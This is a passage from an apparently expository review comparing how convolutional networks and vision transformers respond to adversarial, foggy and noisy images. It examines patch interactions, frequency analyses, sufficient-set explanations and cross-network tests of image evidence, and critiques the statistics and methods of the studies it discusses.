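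The same reasoning applies to their histograms of the average interaction per image, which moved towards negative values under attack, and further in ResNet-18 than in Swin-T. Because that average depends only on the first and last patches revealed, a large negative value mostly means that restoring the last patch of an attacked picture lowers the true-class score, so again it indicates how easily hiding a patch weakens the attack. (Sumiyasu and colleagues averaged 11 sampled orders, including both ends, so this is a rough guide to their values.)

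### Attacks that transfer to other networks

A perturbation computed to fool one network often fools others too, which researchers call transfer. Sumiyasu and colleagues tested whether interactions predict transfer. For each order, they split the attacked images into halves with higher and lower average interactions, then compared how often each half fooled five networks: ResNet-18, Swin-T, AlexNet, ShuffleNet and MobileNet.

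Images with higher interactions at high orders transferred better when the attack was made on ResNet-18, but less well when it was made on Swin-T. Higher (here, less negative) values at high orders suggest that the attack keeps working when some patches are hidden. A perturbation that survives missing patches may also be more likely to survive a change of network. This could explain the ResNet-18 result, but it doesn't explain why Swin-T showed the opposite.

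The difference in success rate between the two halves may be due to chance. Each half has only 25 of the 50 images, so one image changes a success rate by 4 percentage points. If about half the attacks transfer, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 14 points. The results for successive orders come from the same images, so a smooth trend across orders adds little independent support.

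The choice of target networks also makes a difference between the two sources more likely. Apart from ResNet-18 and Swin-T themselves, all the targets are convolutional, so attacks made on ResNet-18 mostly had to transfer to networks of the same family, while attacks made on Swin-T had to transfer from a transformer to convolutional networks. Adding several transformers as targets would show whether the reversal depends on the source network or on how much it resembles the target.

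### The comparison with spatial frequency

Sumiyasu and colleagues compare this reversal to a difference in the frequencies that attacks disturb. A Fourier transform breaks an image into waves. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes in brightness across large areas, and high-frequency waves describe fine detail. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase, which determines where its crests fall.

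Kim and colleagues designed an attack that can change any of these components. If $M$ and $\phi$ are the magnitudes and phases of a picture and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels, the attacked picture is

$$X' = \mathcal F^{-1}\bigl\{M\,\delta_{\mathrm{mag}}\; e^{\,i(\phi+\delta_{\mathrm{phase}})}\bigr\} + \delta_{\mathrm{pixel}}$$

with pixel values then clipped to the valid range. In their main experiments they optimised one of the three perturbations at a time and compared attacks that degraded the picture equally. Changing pixels was the most effective attack on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, but changing phases was the most effective on ViT and Swin-B. The phase attack mostly distorted high frequencies when it targeted ResNet-50 and low frequencies when it targeted transformers. Restricting it to the highest frequencies made it more effective against ResNet-50 and much less effective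 against ViT-B.

Unlike the other transformers, DeiT-S was more vulnerable to pixel changes, as a ResNet is. Kim and colleagues attribute this to distillation from a convolutional teacher, and a DeiT-S trained without distillation was indeed more vulnerable to phase changes. The frequencies that an attack exploits therefore depend on training as well as architecture.

Other studies of frequency only partly agree. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that ViT resists high-frequency perturbations better than convolutional networks, and that adding ResNet blocks to ViT weakens this resistance. But *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) found that perturbations against ViT spread across the whole spectrum, while those against ResNet-50 concentrate at low frequencies. That study used a different attack, DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation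 that changes the prediction, so the attack method may affect which frequencies matter.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent support for a difference. The researchers removed all frequencies above a cutoff from clean and attacked pictures, then gradually raised the cutoff. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures, convolutional networks classified clean and attacked versions almost equally well at low cutoffs. As finer detail returned, their accuracy on attacked pictures peaked at about 40% and then fell to zero. The transformers ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-B already had a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between clean and attacked accuracy at low cutoffs. The researchers found similar patterns on two other datasets of small pictures.

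Even if the families differ in frequency, that difference only weakly supports the reversal in transfer. An interaction's order is the number of patches in view, whereas frequency describes how finely brightness varies, and a fine pattern can fit inside a single patch. Ren and colleagues argue that the two measures are different because high-order interactions distinguished adversarial images from normal ones better than frequency did. Researchers who treat high orders as global structure would also expect them to correspond to low frequencies, yet Sumiyasu and colleagues relate the high-order result for ResNet-18 to high frequencies.

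The frequency results resemble the curves of mean score more closely. Chen and colleagues revealed a picture frequency by frequency instead of patch by patch. In convolutional networks, the gap between clean and attacked pictures opened late, as it apparently does when patches are revealed, and in transformers it opened earlier. Blurring and the loss of patches could both disrupt a fine perturbation, which would connect the two observations. Testing this requires both measurements on the same attacked pictures.

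### Fog and Gaussian noise

Corrupted images changed interactions in a different way. Sumiyasu and colleagues took 50 ImageNet-C images with fog at the highest of five severity levels and examined those the networks misclassified. Low-order interactions were weaker than on correctly classified clean images, and high-order interactions were moderately stronger. The difference was clearer in Swin-T than in ResNet-18, especially at orders 0.05n to 0.1n. Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel at random, had a similar effect on every network except AlexNet.

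| | Adversarial images | Images with fog or Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Low orders | small decrease in ResNet-18 | weaker interactions |
| High orders | strongly negative in ResNet-18, slightly more negative in Swin-T | moderately stronger interactions |
| Clearer change in | ResNet-18 | Swin-T |
| Photographs compared | the same ones before and after the attack | a separate sample of corrupted pictures |

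Sumiyasu and colleagues conclude that corruption destroys local cooperation between patches and replaces it with useless cooperation on a larger scale. The last row of the table is a reason for caution. The attacked images are altered copies of the clean ones, so the perturbation must cause the difference. The foggy images were misclassified and come from a separate sample, so they may differ from the clean set in more than fog. Swin-T's low-order interactions were also less favourable on clean images that it misclassified, so for Swin-T, at least, a loss at low orders may accompany mistakes in general. Correctly classified foggy images would be the natural control.

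Fog could also weaken low-order interactions simply by reducing contrast and making patches paler and more uniform. If the filler is plain grey, revealing two foggy patches changes the picture less than revealing two clear ones, so all four scores in the formula move closer together. This can't be the full explanation, because noise had a similar effect even though it makes patches less like a plain filler.

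Fog and Gaussian noise produced similar interaction profiles, even though fog mainly affects low frequencies and Gaussian noise has far more high-frequency content. Sumiyasu and colleagues chose noise as a second test because of this difference and because adversarial training helps networks cope with noise but not with fog. If interaction order tracked frequency closely, the two corruptions should have produced different profiles.

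### Noise in the foreground or the background

Interactions between small patches don't show whether a network shifts to other evidence when part of a picture becomes unreliable. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) studied this with about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in which annotators had outlined the object. They kept the pretrained networks fixed, trained only a new final layer for ten broad classes such as bird and ship, and added Gaussian noise either to the object or to its background. Their measure is relative foreground sensitivity,

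$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{\mathrm{bg}} - a_{\mathrm{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

where $a_{\mathrm{bg}}$ is the accuracy with noise in the background, $a_{\mathrm{fg}}$ the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average. Accuracies of 90% and 70% give an RFS of 0.5, while 60% and 40% give only 0.2 for the same gap.

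At low noise levels, transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets. As the noise increased, the transformers' RFS rose, while the ResNets' RFS stayed mostly stable. The formula alone doesn't cause this rise, because its denominator grows sixfold as average accuracy falls from 95% to 70%. RFS can rise over that range only if the gap between the two accuracies grows more than sixfold.

Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers adapt by paying less attention to corrupted regions. A simpler possibility is that transformers tolerate meaningless content better than convolutional networks do. At its highest level, the noise has a standard deviation of 210 brightness levels and hides most of the background, much as noise filler does. Jain and colleagues had already found that such filler distorts ResNet-50's predictions even when the important regions remain visible. Transformers also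 did well when Moayeri and colleagues replaced the background with plain grey, which fits this explanation.

RFS also varied within each family. DeiT had a much lower RFS than ViT, which the researchers think may come from DeiT's heavy augmentation. Adversarial training considerably lowered the RFS of ResNets, so they depended relatively more on the background. This fits with the view of Ren and colleagues, who doubted earlier claims that adversarial training teaches networks the overall shape of the foreground object.

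RFS compares two regions but doesn't measure whether a network depends on them jointly. Adding noise to both regions at once would provide the missing fourth condition. Researchers could then calculate the interaction between the whole object and its background without using black squares or an arbitrary grid.

### Fine-tuning a transformer on corrupted images

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found that training on blurred pictures did not help with noisy ones, and training on noisy pictures did not help with blurred ones. Some benefit might be expected if fog and noise weaken the same interactions. They fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/16 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, and tested them on 1,000 new ones. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, although the pictures are corrupted,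 not attacked. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%, but made almost no difference to accuracy on noisy or clean ones.

This makes it less likely that similar interaction profiles indicate a shared cause that training could correct. The evidence is indirect because Gao and colleagues didn't measure interactions. They also tested blur instead of fog and ViT-B/16 instead of Swin-T, and didn't include a convolutional network.

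They looked for changes inside the network, partly by measuring the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a token attends to a few others and high when it spreads its attention widely. Fine-tuning on blur changed how much blurring altered this entropy, while fine-tuning on noise had little effect in the later layers. The paper describes the direction of the change inconsistently, so it isn't clear whether attention became more or less concentrated.

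They also trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Near the end of the network, they compared the features of each clean picture with those of its corrupted copy. The similarities had nearly the same distribution before and after fine-tuning on blur, even though accuracy rose by about 10 points. The network apparently got better at classifying blurred pictures without making their features more like those of clear ones. If so, a network can change how it handles corrupted images without a large change in its learned features, and the same could be true of the differences between ResNet-18 and Swin-T.

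## How much of the image is enough for a confident prediction

VGGNet, an older convolutional network, can classify most ImageNet photographs confidently from a fifth of the picture. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) cut each of the 50,000 validation images into a 7×7 grid and searched for small groups of patches that preserved the network's prediction. For 80% of the images, they found a group of 10 patches or fewer. The other 20% needed between 11 and 49 patches.

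They call such a group a minimal sufficient explanation, or a sufficient set for short. Let $p(N)$ be the probability that the network gives its predicted class when only the patches in $N$ are visible, and $p_{\text{full}}$ the probability on the whole picture. Then $N$ is a sufficient set if

$$p(N)\ \ge\ 0.9\,p_{\text{full}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(L)\ <\ 0.9\,p_{\text{full}}\ \text{ for every smaller } L\subset N$$

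A sufficient set is enough evidence for the class the network predicts, even if that class is wrong. A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet photographs. In one example, VGGNet classified a seashore as a shopping cart because of a coastal fence. The fence and its reflection together gave "shopping cart" a probability of more than 83%. The fence alone gave 52%, and the reflection alone was not enough.

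The fence is a sub-explanation, which is a part of a sufficient set that preserves some of the network's confidence. Sub-explanations show how the patches in a set combine. If the network had lost almost all its confidence with only the fence visible, it would have needed the fence and the reflection together. Instead, the fence alone preserved some of the confidence, and the reflection added to it.

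Shitole and colleagues also tested whether people can use this information. Students saw two partly covered versions of a photograph and predicted which would get the higher confidence. With a diagram of sufficient sets and their subsets, they averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 with two kinds of heat map. Random guessing would average 5. Another group saw the sufficient sets without their subsets and did significantly worse than those with the full diagram. Knowing which sets are sufficient evidently doesn't tell people how much the confidence falls when part of a set is missing.

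### The search and the deletions

There are about 451 million ways to choose 8 patches out of 49, so nobody can test them all. Jiang and colleagues follow Shitole and colleagues in using a beam search, which keeps a few promising groups at each step and abandons the rest. With a beam width of 5, it works like this:

1. Compute a heat map for the image and average it over each of the 49 patches.
2. Start with the five highest-ranked patches, as five groups of one.
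3. Extend each group in many ways, adding a different high-ranked patch each time. Shitole and colleagues try 15 patches per group, which makes 75 candidates.
4. Fill in the hidden patches of each candidate, run the network, and keep the five candidates with the highest confidence.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the groups reach 90% of the full-image confidence.

With these numbers, getting from one patch to eight takes 525 candidate runs. Shitole and colleagues describe the beam width as a limit on the number of sets the search returns. But both papers report average numbers of sets above that limit, so their searches probably continue after some sets have reached the threshold.

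Jiang and colleagues then deleted one patch at a time from each sufficient set, trying every possible choice, and ran the network on what remained. They continued from each result until the confidence fell below 50% of its full-image value, and counted how many subsets kept at least 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of that value. They did this for the first 5,000 ImageNet validation images, mostly filling the hidden patches with a heavily blurred copy of the image. The computation took 30 seconds per image for ResNet-50 and 765 seconds for Swin-T, which has far more subsets above the 50% cut-off.

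The search may miss the smallest sets because it can drop a group that would have become sufficient with one more patch. It also depends on a heat map to choose which patches to try. Shitole and colleagues found slightly fewer sets for a ResNet than for VGGNet, and suspected that the heat maps were responsible. In any comparison between networks, one with a less useful heat map could appear to need more patches than it does.

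Extra patches can also lower the confidence. When Shitole and colleagues treat a network's decision as a logical formula, they assume that this doesn't happen. But on a picture of a harvester, Jiang and colleagues show three small groups of patches that give 116%, 117% and 135% of the full-image confidence, so the rest of the picture must have lowered confidence in the right answer. The deletion step could therefore stop at a subset that gives 45% of the full-image confidence and miss a smaller one inside it that gives 55%, unless it reached the smaller one by another route.

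### Compositional and disjunctive behaviour

In compositional behaviour, confidence falls gradually as patches disappear from a sufficient set. Jiang and colleagues compare this to "a linear or sublinear sum". They also write in their abstract that compositional networks "jointly consider" several parts of the image. This could suggest that the networks need all the parts at once, but a network that did would behave in the opposite way, losing its confidence as soon as one part disappeared.

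The functions of four patches from the discussion of orders illustrate the difference. Here each function's score is its share of the full confidence.

| Function | Sufficient sets | Patches in each | Subsets keeping at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the patches | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Any one patch | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| At least three patches | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| All four patches | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The sum is compositional. Its only sufficient set is the whole image, but every group of three patches keeps 75% of the total and every pair keeps 50%. The function that needs all four patches has the same sufficient set, so only the results on smaller subsets distinguish it from the sum. The function that accepts any one patch is disjunctive, because several small sets are each enough. "At least three" is also disjunctive, because any of four groups is enough, though every patch within a group is necessary.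 Shitole and colleagues regard this structure as typical of a network's decisions.

The number of alternatives depends on how much two sets may overlap. In "at least three", any two of the four groups share two patches. Shitole and colleagues count sets as different only if they share fewer than two patches, so they would count only one set for this function. The published counts for VGG also depend on the method, and none of them is the number of ways in which VGG can recognise a picture. For VGGNet, the widest search by Shitole and colleagues found an average of 1.87 sets per image when sets could not share patches and 4.51 when they could share one. Another table in the same paper reports only one non-overlapping set for 79% of images, which implies an average nearer 1.2 than 1.87. Jiang and colleagues report 6.93 for VGG-19, but they use a different filling and beam width, and their plots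 for individual images allow sets to overlap by up to half.

### ResNet, DeiT, Swin and ConvNeXt compared

The table gives the averages per image for the networks that matter most here, with blurred filling.

| Network | Sufficient sets | Mean size (of 49 patches) | Sub-explanations keeping ≥80% | Sub-explanations keeping ≥50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.76 | 7.28 | 54 | 297 |
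| ResNet-50, three newer recipes | 9.52 to 11.01 | 5.94 to 6.37 | 89 to 194 | 332 to 592 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 980 | 5,360 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 72 | 2,408 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 222 | 7,268 |

Swin-T has 24 times as many sub-explanations at the 50% level as the older ResNet-50, and DeiT-S has 8 times as many. Two other transformers, PiT-S and Nest-T, have 3,862 and 6,006. This suggests that transformers come closer to adding up their evidence, while a ResNet is more likely to need every patch in a particular group. The reverse would be expected if ResNets worked by adding up local cues.

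ConvNeXt-T has no attention but has 5,360 sub-explanations, more than DeiT-S. Transformers that learned from a convolutional teacher have only a few hundred, like the ResNets. The count therefore doesn't distinguish convolutional networks from transformers. In an earlier version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues classified networks with attention in local windows, such as Swin, as compositional, and networks with global attention, such as DeiT, as disjunctive. In the 2024 version, they group the undistilled DeiT-S with Swin as compositional.

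Training also has a large effect on ResNet-50. The three newer recipes, which use heavier augmentation, reduce its average sufficient set by 0.9 to 1.3 patches, more than the 0.7-patch difference between the older ResNet-50 and Swin-T. Because ResNet-50's sets were already smaller than Swin-T's, the newer recipes widen the gap to about two patches, and they also give ResNet-50 more sufficient sets. A comparison that used only the older ResNet-50 would understate the difference in set size between these two architectures under modern training.

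To see how much the results vary between training runs, Jiang and colleagues trained several networks three times each from different random starts. At the 50% level, Swin-T averaged 6,349 sub-explanations (standard deviation 488), DeiT-S averaged 3,731 (1,257), and a ResNet-50 trained with another modern recipe averaged 214 (68). Chance differences between runs are far too small to explain the gap between ResNet-50 and the two transformers.

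Differences between training runs matter for finer comparisons. The size of DeiT-S's sufficient sets had a standard deviation of 0.74 patches between runs, which is more than the 0.44-patch difference between the pretrained DeiT-S and the older ResNet-50 in the table. That difference is too small to support the conclusion that DeiT-S needs more of the image than that ResNet does. Jiang and colleagues also did not repeat the older ResNet-50's training, so its variation between runs is unknown.

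The networks overlap more than the averages suggest. For many images, most of the networks have only a few sufficient sets, of similar sizes. For a picture of a school bus, however, a distilled DeiT-S had 50 sufficient sets, while the other networks had between 3 and 19. The newer convolutional networks and the distilled transformers can classify up to 20% of images from two patches, compared with about 10% for the undistilled transformers.

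All of these images are clean. Jiang and colleagues suggest that compositional networks may resist adversarial images better because they rely less on a few local features, but they say they lack concrete evidence for this.

Sumiyasu and colleagues measured signed interactions and found that pairs of patches in Swin-T cooperated at order 0, which wouldn't happen in a network that only adds up evidence. Their finding may be consistent with these results, because order 0 leaves just two small patches visible, while a typical sufficient set for Swin-T covers 16% of the picture. A network could need several fragments before it recognises anything, and then add up further evidence.

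### Why larger sets give larger counts

A set of 6 patches has 62 non-empty proper subsets, and a set of 8 has 254. A network with larger sufficient sets therefore has more subsets to count, even if it loses confidence in the same way. Suppose that a set starts with 90% of the full confidence and that each of its $k$ patches contributes an equal share. After $j$ deletions, the remaining share is

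$$0.9\left(1-\frac{j}{k}\right)$$

which is at least 50% as long as $j\le 4k/9$. Every set in the next table is equally compositional by this definition.

| Patches in the set | All non-empty proper subsets | Subsets keeping ≥50% | The same, counted once per order of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62 | 21 | 36 |
| 8 | 254 | 92 | 400 |
| 12 | 4,094 | 1,585 | 108,384 |
| 16 | 65,534 | 26,332 | about 64 million |

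Increasing a set from 6 patches to 8 more than quadruples the number of sub-explanations, and increasing it from 8 to 16 multiplies that number by nearly 300. A few images with large sets can therefore dominate the average. If 153 of the 5,000 images each had nine sets of 16 patches, and the rest had no sub-explanations, the average would equal Swin-T's 7,268. Shitole and colleagues' result for VGGNet suggests that sets of this size occur.

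The reported averages can't describe typical sets unless some subsets were counted more than once. Nine sets of eight patches have 2,286 subsets in total, less than a third of the number reported for Swin-T. ConvNeXt-T has about ten sets of six patches, with about 640 subsets in total, but Jiang and colleagues report 980 subsets that keep at least 80% of the confidence and 5,360 that keep at least 50%.

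Jiang and colleagues may have counted some subsets of patches more than once. They describe a separate tree of deletions for each sufficient set and count the nodes. Deleting the head and then the wing leaves the same patches as deleting the wing and then the head, but in a tree the two orders end at different nodes. Shitole and colleagues avoid this by using a graph in which each node is a distinct set of patches. Jiang and colleagues don't mention merging duplicates. Without merging, a subset that remains after three deletions counts six times, and one that remains after five counts 120 times, which exaggerates the lead of any network whose predictions survive many deletions. A subset shared by two sufficient sets would also count twice.

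Swin-T's total is about 36 million nodes over 5,000 images. A single 16-patch set that lost confidence evenly would produce 64 million if every order of deletion counted separately. So either the program merged duplicates, or it stopped early on large sets, or no large set lost confidence that evenly. We can't tell which from the paper's description.

Average set size can't fully explain why some networks have more sub-explanations than others. ConvNeXt-T has smaller sufficient sets on average than the older ResNet-50 but 18 times as many sub-explanations. PiT-S and VGG-19 have sets of nearly the same average size, 7.49 and 7.17 patches, but PiT-S has 12 times as many sub-explanations. These comparisons are the best evidence that the networks lose confidence at different rates. The full distribution of sizes would make this evidence stronger, because two networks with the same average can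 have very different numbers of large sets. Repeating the training wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because the same few images could produce the large counts in every run.

A fairer comparison would hold the size of the sufficient sets fixed. For instance, it could use only sufficient sets of eight patches and compare models by the average share of confidence left after deleting one, two and three patches. Jiang and colleagues' deletions already produce the numbers needed for this comparison.

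### The choice of threshold

The ranking also changes with the share of confidence that a subset must keep. At 80%, DeiT-S has 72 sub-explanations, fewer than any of the three newer ResNet-50s in the table, which have 89 to 194. At 50%, it has at least four times as many as any of them. An even division of confidence among patches could produce this pattern. If eight patches contribute equally and together keep 90% of the confidence, deleting one leaves 79%, so the set has no sub-explanations at the 80% level, although 92 of its subsets keep at least half. ConvNeXt-T has 980 sub-explanations at the 80% level, which suggests that its confidence falls more slowly than it would under an even division, with many patches whose removal lowers it very little.

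These thresholds are fractions of each network's confidence in the full image, so the drop in log-odds between them is larger for a more confident network. Suppose one network gives the full image a probability of 99% and another gives it 60%. To fall from 90% to 50% of its full confidence, the first has to go from 89.1% to 49.5%, a loss of 2.1 points of log-odds. The second has to go from 54% to 30%, a loss of 1.0. If each deleted patch lowers both networks' log-odds by the same amount, the more confident network can lose about twice as many patches before it falls below the lower threshold. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may differ in average confidence, and they adjust for this when they test one network on regions chosen by another, but they don't adjust the counts of sub-explanations.

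### Blurred and grey filling

The comparison between ResNet-50 and Swin-T depends heavily on what replaces the hidden patches. Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis for four networks with the hidden pixels set to zero, which they call grey. One of the four, LeViT-256, is a transformer trained with a convolutional network as its teacher.

| Network | Mean size, blur | Mean size, grey | Keeping ≥50%, blur | Keeping ≥50%, grey |
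|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 7.28 | 7.65 | 297 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.14 | 6.98 | 5,360 | 769 |
| Swin-T | 8.01 | 6.99 | 7,268 | 1,374 |
| LeViT-256 | 5.50 | 6.33 | 254 | 235 |

Swin-T's lead over ResNet-50 shrinks from about 24 times to 6 times, and ConvNeXt-T's shrinks from 18 times to 3 times. At the 80% level, ConvNeXt-T drops from 980 sub-explanations to 81, while Swin-T drops only from 222 to 171, so Swin-T ends up with more than ConvNeXt-T.

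Blur may inflate the larger counts because it leaves a deleted patch faintly visible. If a completely blurred picture still gives a network 30% of its full confidence, deleting all the patches of a sufficient set would take it from 90% down to about 30% instead of zero. If that loss is spread evenly across the patches, a set of eight can lose five and stay above 50%, so 218 of its subsets qualify instead of 92. A network that recognises blurred objects well would look more compositional for that reason alone.

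Grey filling may err in the other direction. If missingness bias lowers the confidence, deleting a patch reduces it by more than the loss of the patch's evidence alone would. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues regard grey as the more adversarial filling. Neither 24 nor 6 can be taken as the true ratio, which need not lie between them because the two fillings err differently.

Swin-T's sufficient sets are also smaller than ResNet-50's when the filling is grey, although they are larger when it is blur. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and LeViT-256 all require more patches with grey than with blur, which is expected if grey makes recognition harder. Shitole and colleagues also found that a given number of patches could explain VGGNet's predictions on more images when they used blur instead of black.

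Jiang and colleagues suggest that grey weakens the evidence for every class, including the ones Swin-T might confuse with the right one. Class probabilities sum to 1, so weakening the rivals can make a set sufficient without adding evidence for the right class. If the output for the right class is 5 and the output for its only serious rival is 4, the softmax gives the right class 73%. Lowering the rival's output to 2 raises that to 95%. This explanation is possible but untested, and it would also have to account for why the other three networks showed the opposite effect.

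The claim that Swin-T needs more of the image than ResNet-50 therefore doesn't hold when the filling changes from blur to grey. With blur, all the undistilled transformers needed larger sets of patches on average than ConvNeXt-T and the newer ResNets, but with grey, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T needed almost the same number of patches. Jiang and colleagues did not test DeiT-S or the newer ResNets with grey.

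Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T still have higher counts at every threshold. ConvNeXt-T's higher count with either filling also shows that a network doesn't need attention to keep its confidence on many partial sets. It remains unclear how large the difference is and how much of it comes from a minority of images with large sets.

Swin-T also has more sufficient sets than the older ResNet-50 with both fillings, 8.90 against 6.76 with blur and 10.03 against 6.62 with grey. With grey, its sets are more numerous and smaller, which is typical of a disjunctive network, but it also has six times as many sub-explanations, which is typical of a compositional one. A network can therefore become more disjunctive and more compositional at the same time.

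In the grey results, ResNet-50 keeps 90% of its confidence with an average of 41 of the 49 patches set to zero, whereas Naseer and colleagues reduced its accuracy to chance by setting a random half of the patches to zero. The test here is much easier because the search tries hundreds of groups of patches and keeps the best, rather than using a random selection. The patches are also twice as wide as Naseer and colleagues' 16-pixel squares, and Shitole and colleagues round off the edges of the visible regions so that sharp corners don't register as features. ResNet-50 can evidently recognise many objects from a small part of the image, provided that it is the right part and the mask doesn't break it into fragments.

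## Whether the two families use the same parts of the image

Two networks that both add up evidence could still rely on different parts of an image, such as a bird's head for one and its wing for the other. A region that is enough for ResNet-50 to classify the image may therefore not be enough for Swin-T. Jiang and colleagues looked for such differences with a method they call cross-testing, in which they find the regions that matter to one network and show them to another.

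### Cross-testing

To test Swin-T on ResNet-50's regions, they first compute a heat map for ResNet-50 with iGOS++. This method searches for small regions that keep a network confident when they are visible and make it lose confidence when they are hidden. They then take a heavily blurred copy of the picture and reveal its pixels in the order of ResNet-50's heat map until the whole picture is sharp. Swin-T's average confidence over all these steps is the insertion score $s$. Some networks are more confident than others on every image, so they rescale it:

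$$\bar s = \frac{s-b}{t-b}$$

Here $t$ is Swin-T's average confidence on complete images and $b$ its average on fully blurred ones. If $s$ is 0.62, $t$ is 0.80 and $b$ is 0.05, the normalised score is 0.76. The later steps show nearly the whole picture, so even a random order of pixels would score well above zero. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that two networks share 80% of their evidence.

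| Network tested | VGG-19's regions | ResNet-50's | ConvNeXt-T's | Swin-T's | DeiT-S's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50, older training | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Swin-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

Jiang and colleagues projected the scores of 19 networks onto a two-dimensional map, where networks that respond well to each other's regions lie close together. They describe five rough clusters: older convolutional networks, ResNet-50s with newer training, ConvNeXts, undistilled transformers and distilled transformers. Distillation moves transformers closer to the convolutional networks. Training also matters for convolutional networks, since the newer ResNet-50s are in a different cluster from the older one.

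The individual scores separate the families less clearly than the map does. Swin-T scores 0.82 on ResNet-50's regions and 0.79 on those of DeiT-S, another transformer. When the researchers set the hidden pixels to zero instead of blurring them, Swin-T still scores higher on ResNet-50's regions, at 0.67 compared with 0.60 on DeiT-S's.

Two copies of Swin-T trained from different random starts scored 0.87 on each other's regions, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Swin-T scored 0.82 on ResNet-50's regions, only one standard deviation lower. The evidence for a difference is stronger when ResNet-50s are tested on Swin-T's regions. Three ResNet-50s with newer training scored 0.77 to 0.80, while copies of another modern ResNet-50 scored 0.89 on each other's regions, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

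### Why the scores are asymmetric

Image regions selected using VGG-19 or the older ResNet-50 work well as evidence for most networks, but regions selected using ConvNeXt-T work less well for those two. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks use fewer features, and that these are probably a subset of the features newer networks use.

But ConvNeXt-T's regions generally work less well than Swin-T's for the other networks. Replacing Swin-T's regions with ConvNeXt-T's lowers the older ResNet-50's score by 5 points out of 100 and DeiT-S's by 6. The older networks may also be worse at recognising partly blurred pictures, whichever regions are sharp. Normalisation doesn't correct for this, because it uses only each network's confidence on complete and fully blurred pictures.

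The researchers repeated the test with Score-CAM, which builds a heat map from a network's internal feature maps, weighting each by its effect on the class score. The projection showed similar trends, except that LeViT-256 became an outlier. But all seven networks other than VGG-19 scored higher on VGG-19's regions than on their own. Swin-T, for example, scored 0.71 on VGG-19's regions and 0.68 on its own. A network can't depend more on another network's evidence than on its own, so Score-CAM must produce better maps for VGG-19. Part of the asymmetry in this check therefore comes from the quality of the maps.

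iGOS++ is much better at finding regions that satisfy the network it is applied to, so this problem should be smaller in the main results. It may not be absent, though. With hidden pixels set to zero, ConvNeXt-T scored 0.71 on ResNet-50's regions and 0.68 on its own.

### Gains from combining networks

Jiang and colleagues also averaged the predictions of ConvNeXt-T (82.1% accuracy), Swin-T (81.2%) and a newer ResNet-50 (80.0%), and the averaged predictions were 82.9% accurate. They suggest that networks from different clusters complement each other because they sometimes use different features.

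A gain of 0.8 percentage points from averaging the networks' predictions is weak evidence that they use different parts of the image. Averaging also tends to help when the networks share an architecture, because each makes some mistakes that the others don't. The natural control would be to average three ConvNeXt-Ts trained from different initializations. Even a large gain wouldn't show that the networks use different parts of the image, because they can get different information from the same regions.

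The small gain suggests that the networks' mistakes overlap a lot. If the three networks made mistakes independently, at least two would be right on about 91% of images, so a majority vote would reach that accuracy.

### Comparing where the sufficient regions lie

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, directly compared where the evidence is in the image. They searched for a nearly minimal set of pixels that preserves a network's top class when all other pixels are set to a fixed value. Jiang and colleagues instead require the set to preserve 90% of the network's confidence on the full image. Kelly and colleagues object that when the full-image confidence is low, such a set might not produce the original class. Their own sets always produce it, but sometimes with very low confidence.

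The study tested 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found statistically significant differences between architectures in both the size and the position of the sets. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and EVA, a transformer, differed most from the others, so this division doesn't follow the two families. The networks also differed in number of weights and pretraining data, so the study can't isolate the effect of architecture.

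One of their measures of overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ is the Dice coefficient,

$$\mathrm{DC} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixels in common. It also depends on size. If one set covers 5% of the image and lies entirely inside another that covers 25%, the coefficient is only 0.33, even though both networks respond to the smaller region.

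Differences in position are hard to interpret because a network usually has several sufficient sets. In Kelly and colleagues' comparison, ResNet-152's set for a picture of a seashell had no pixels in common with another network's. But they compared only the top-ranked set from each network, and ResNet-152 might also have recognised the shell from the other region. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) conclude that ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny often rely on different sufficient evidence. They optimised a mask for each network and replaced the hidden pixels with a mixture of blurred and distorted content from the same picture. The same objection applies, because each search may have found only one of several sufficient regions. A cross-test shows whether a network can also use the region found for the other.

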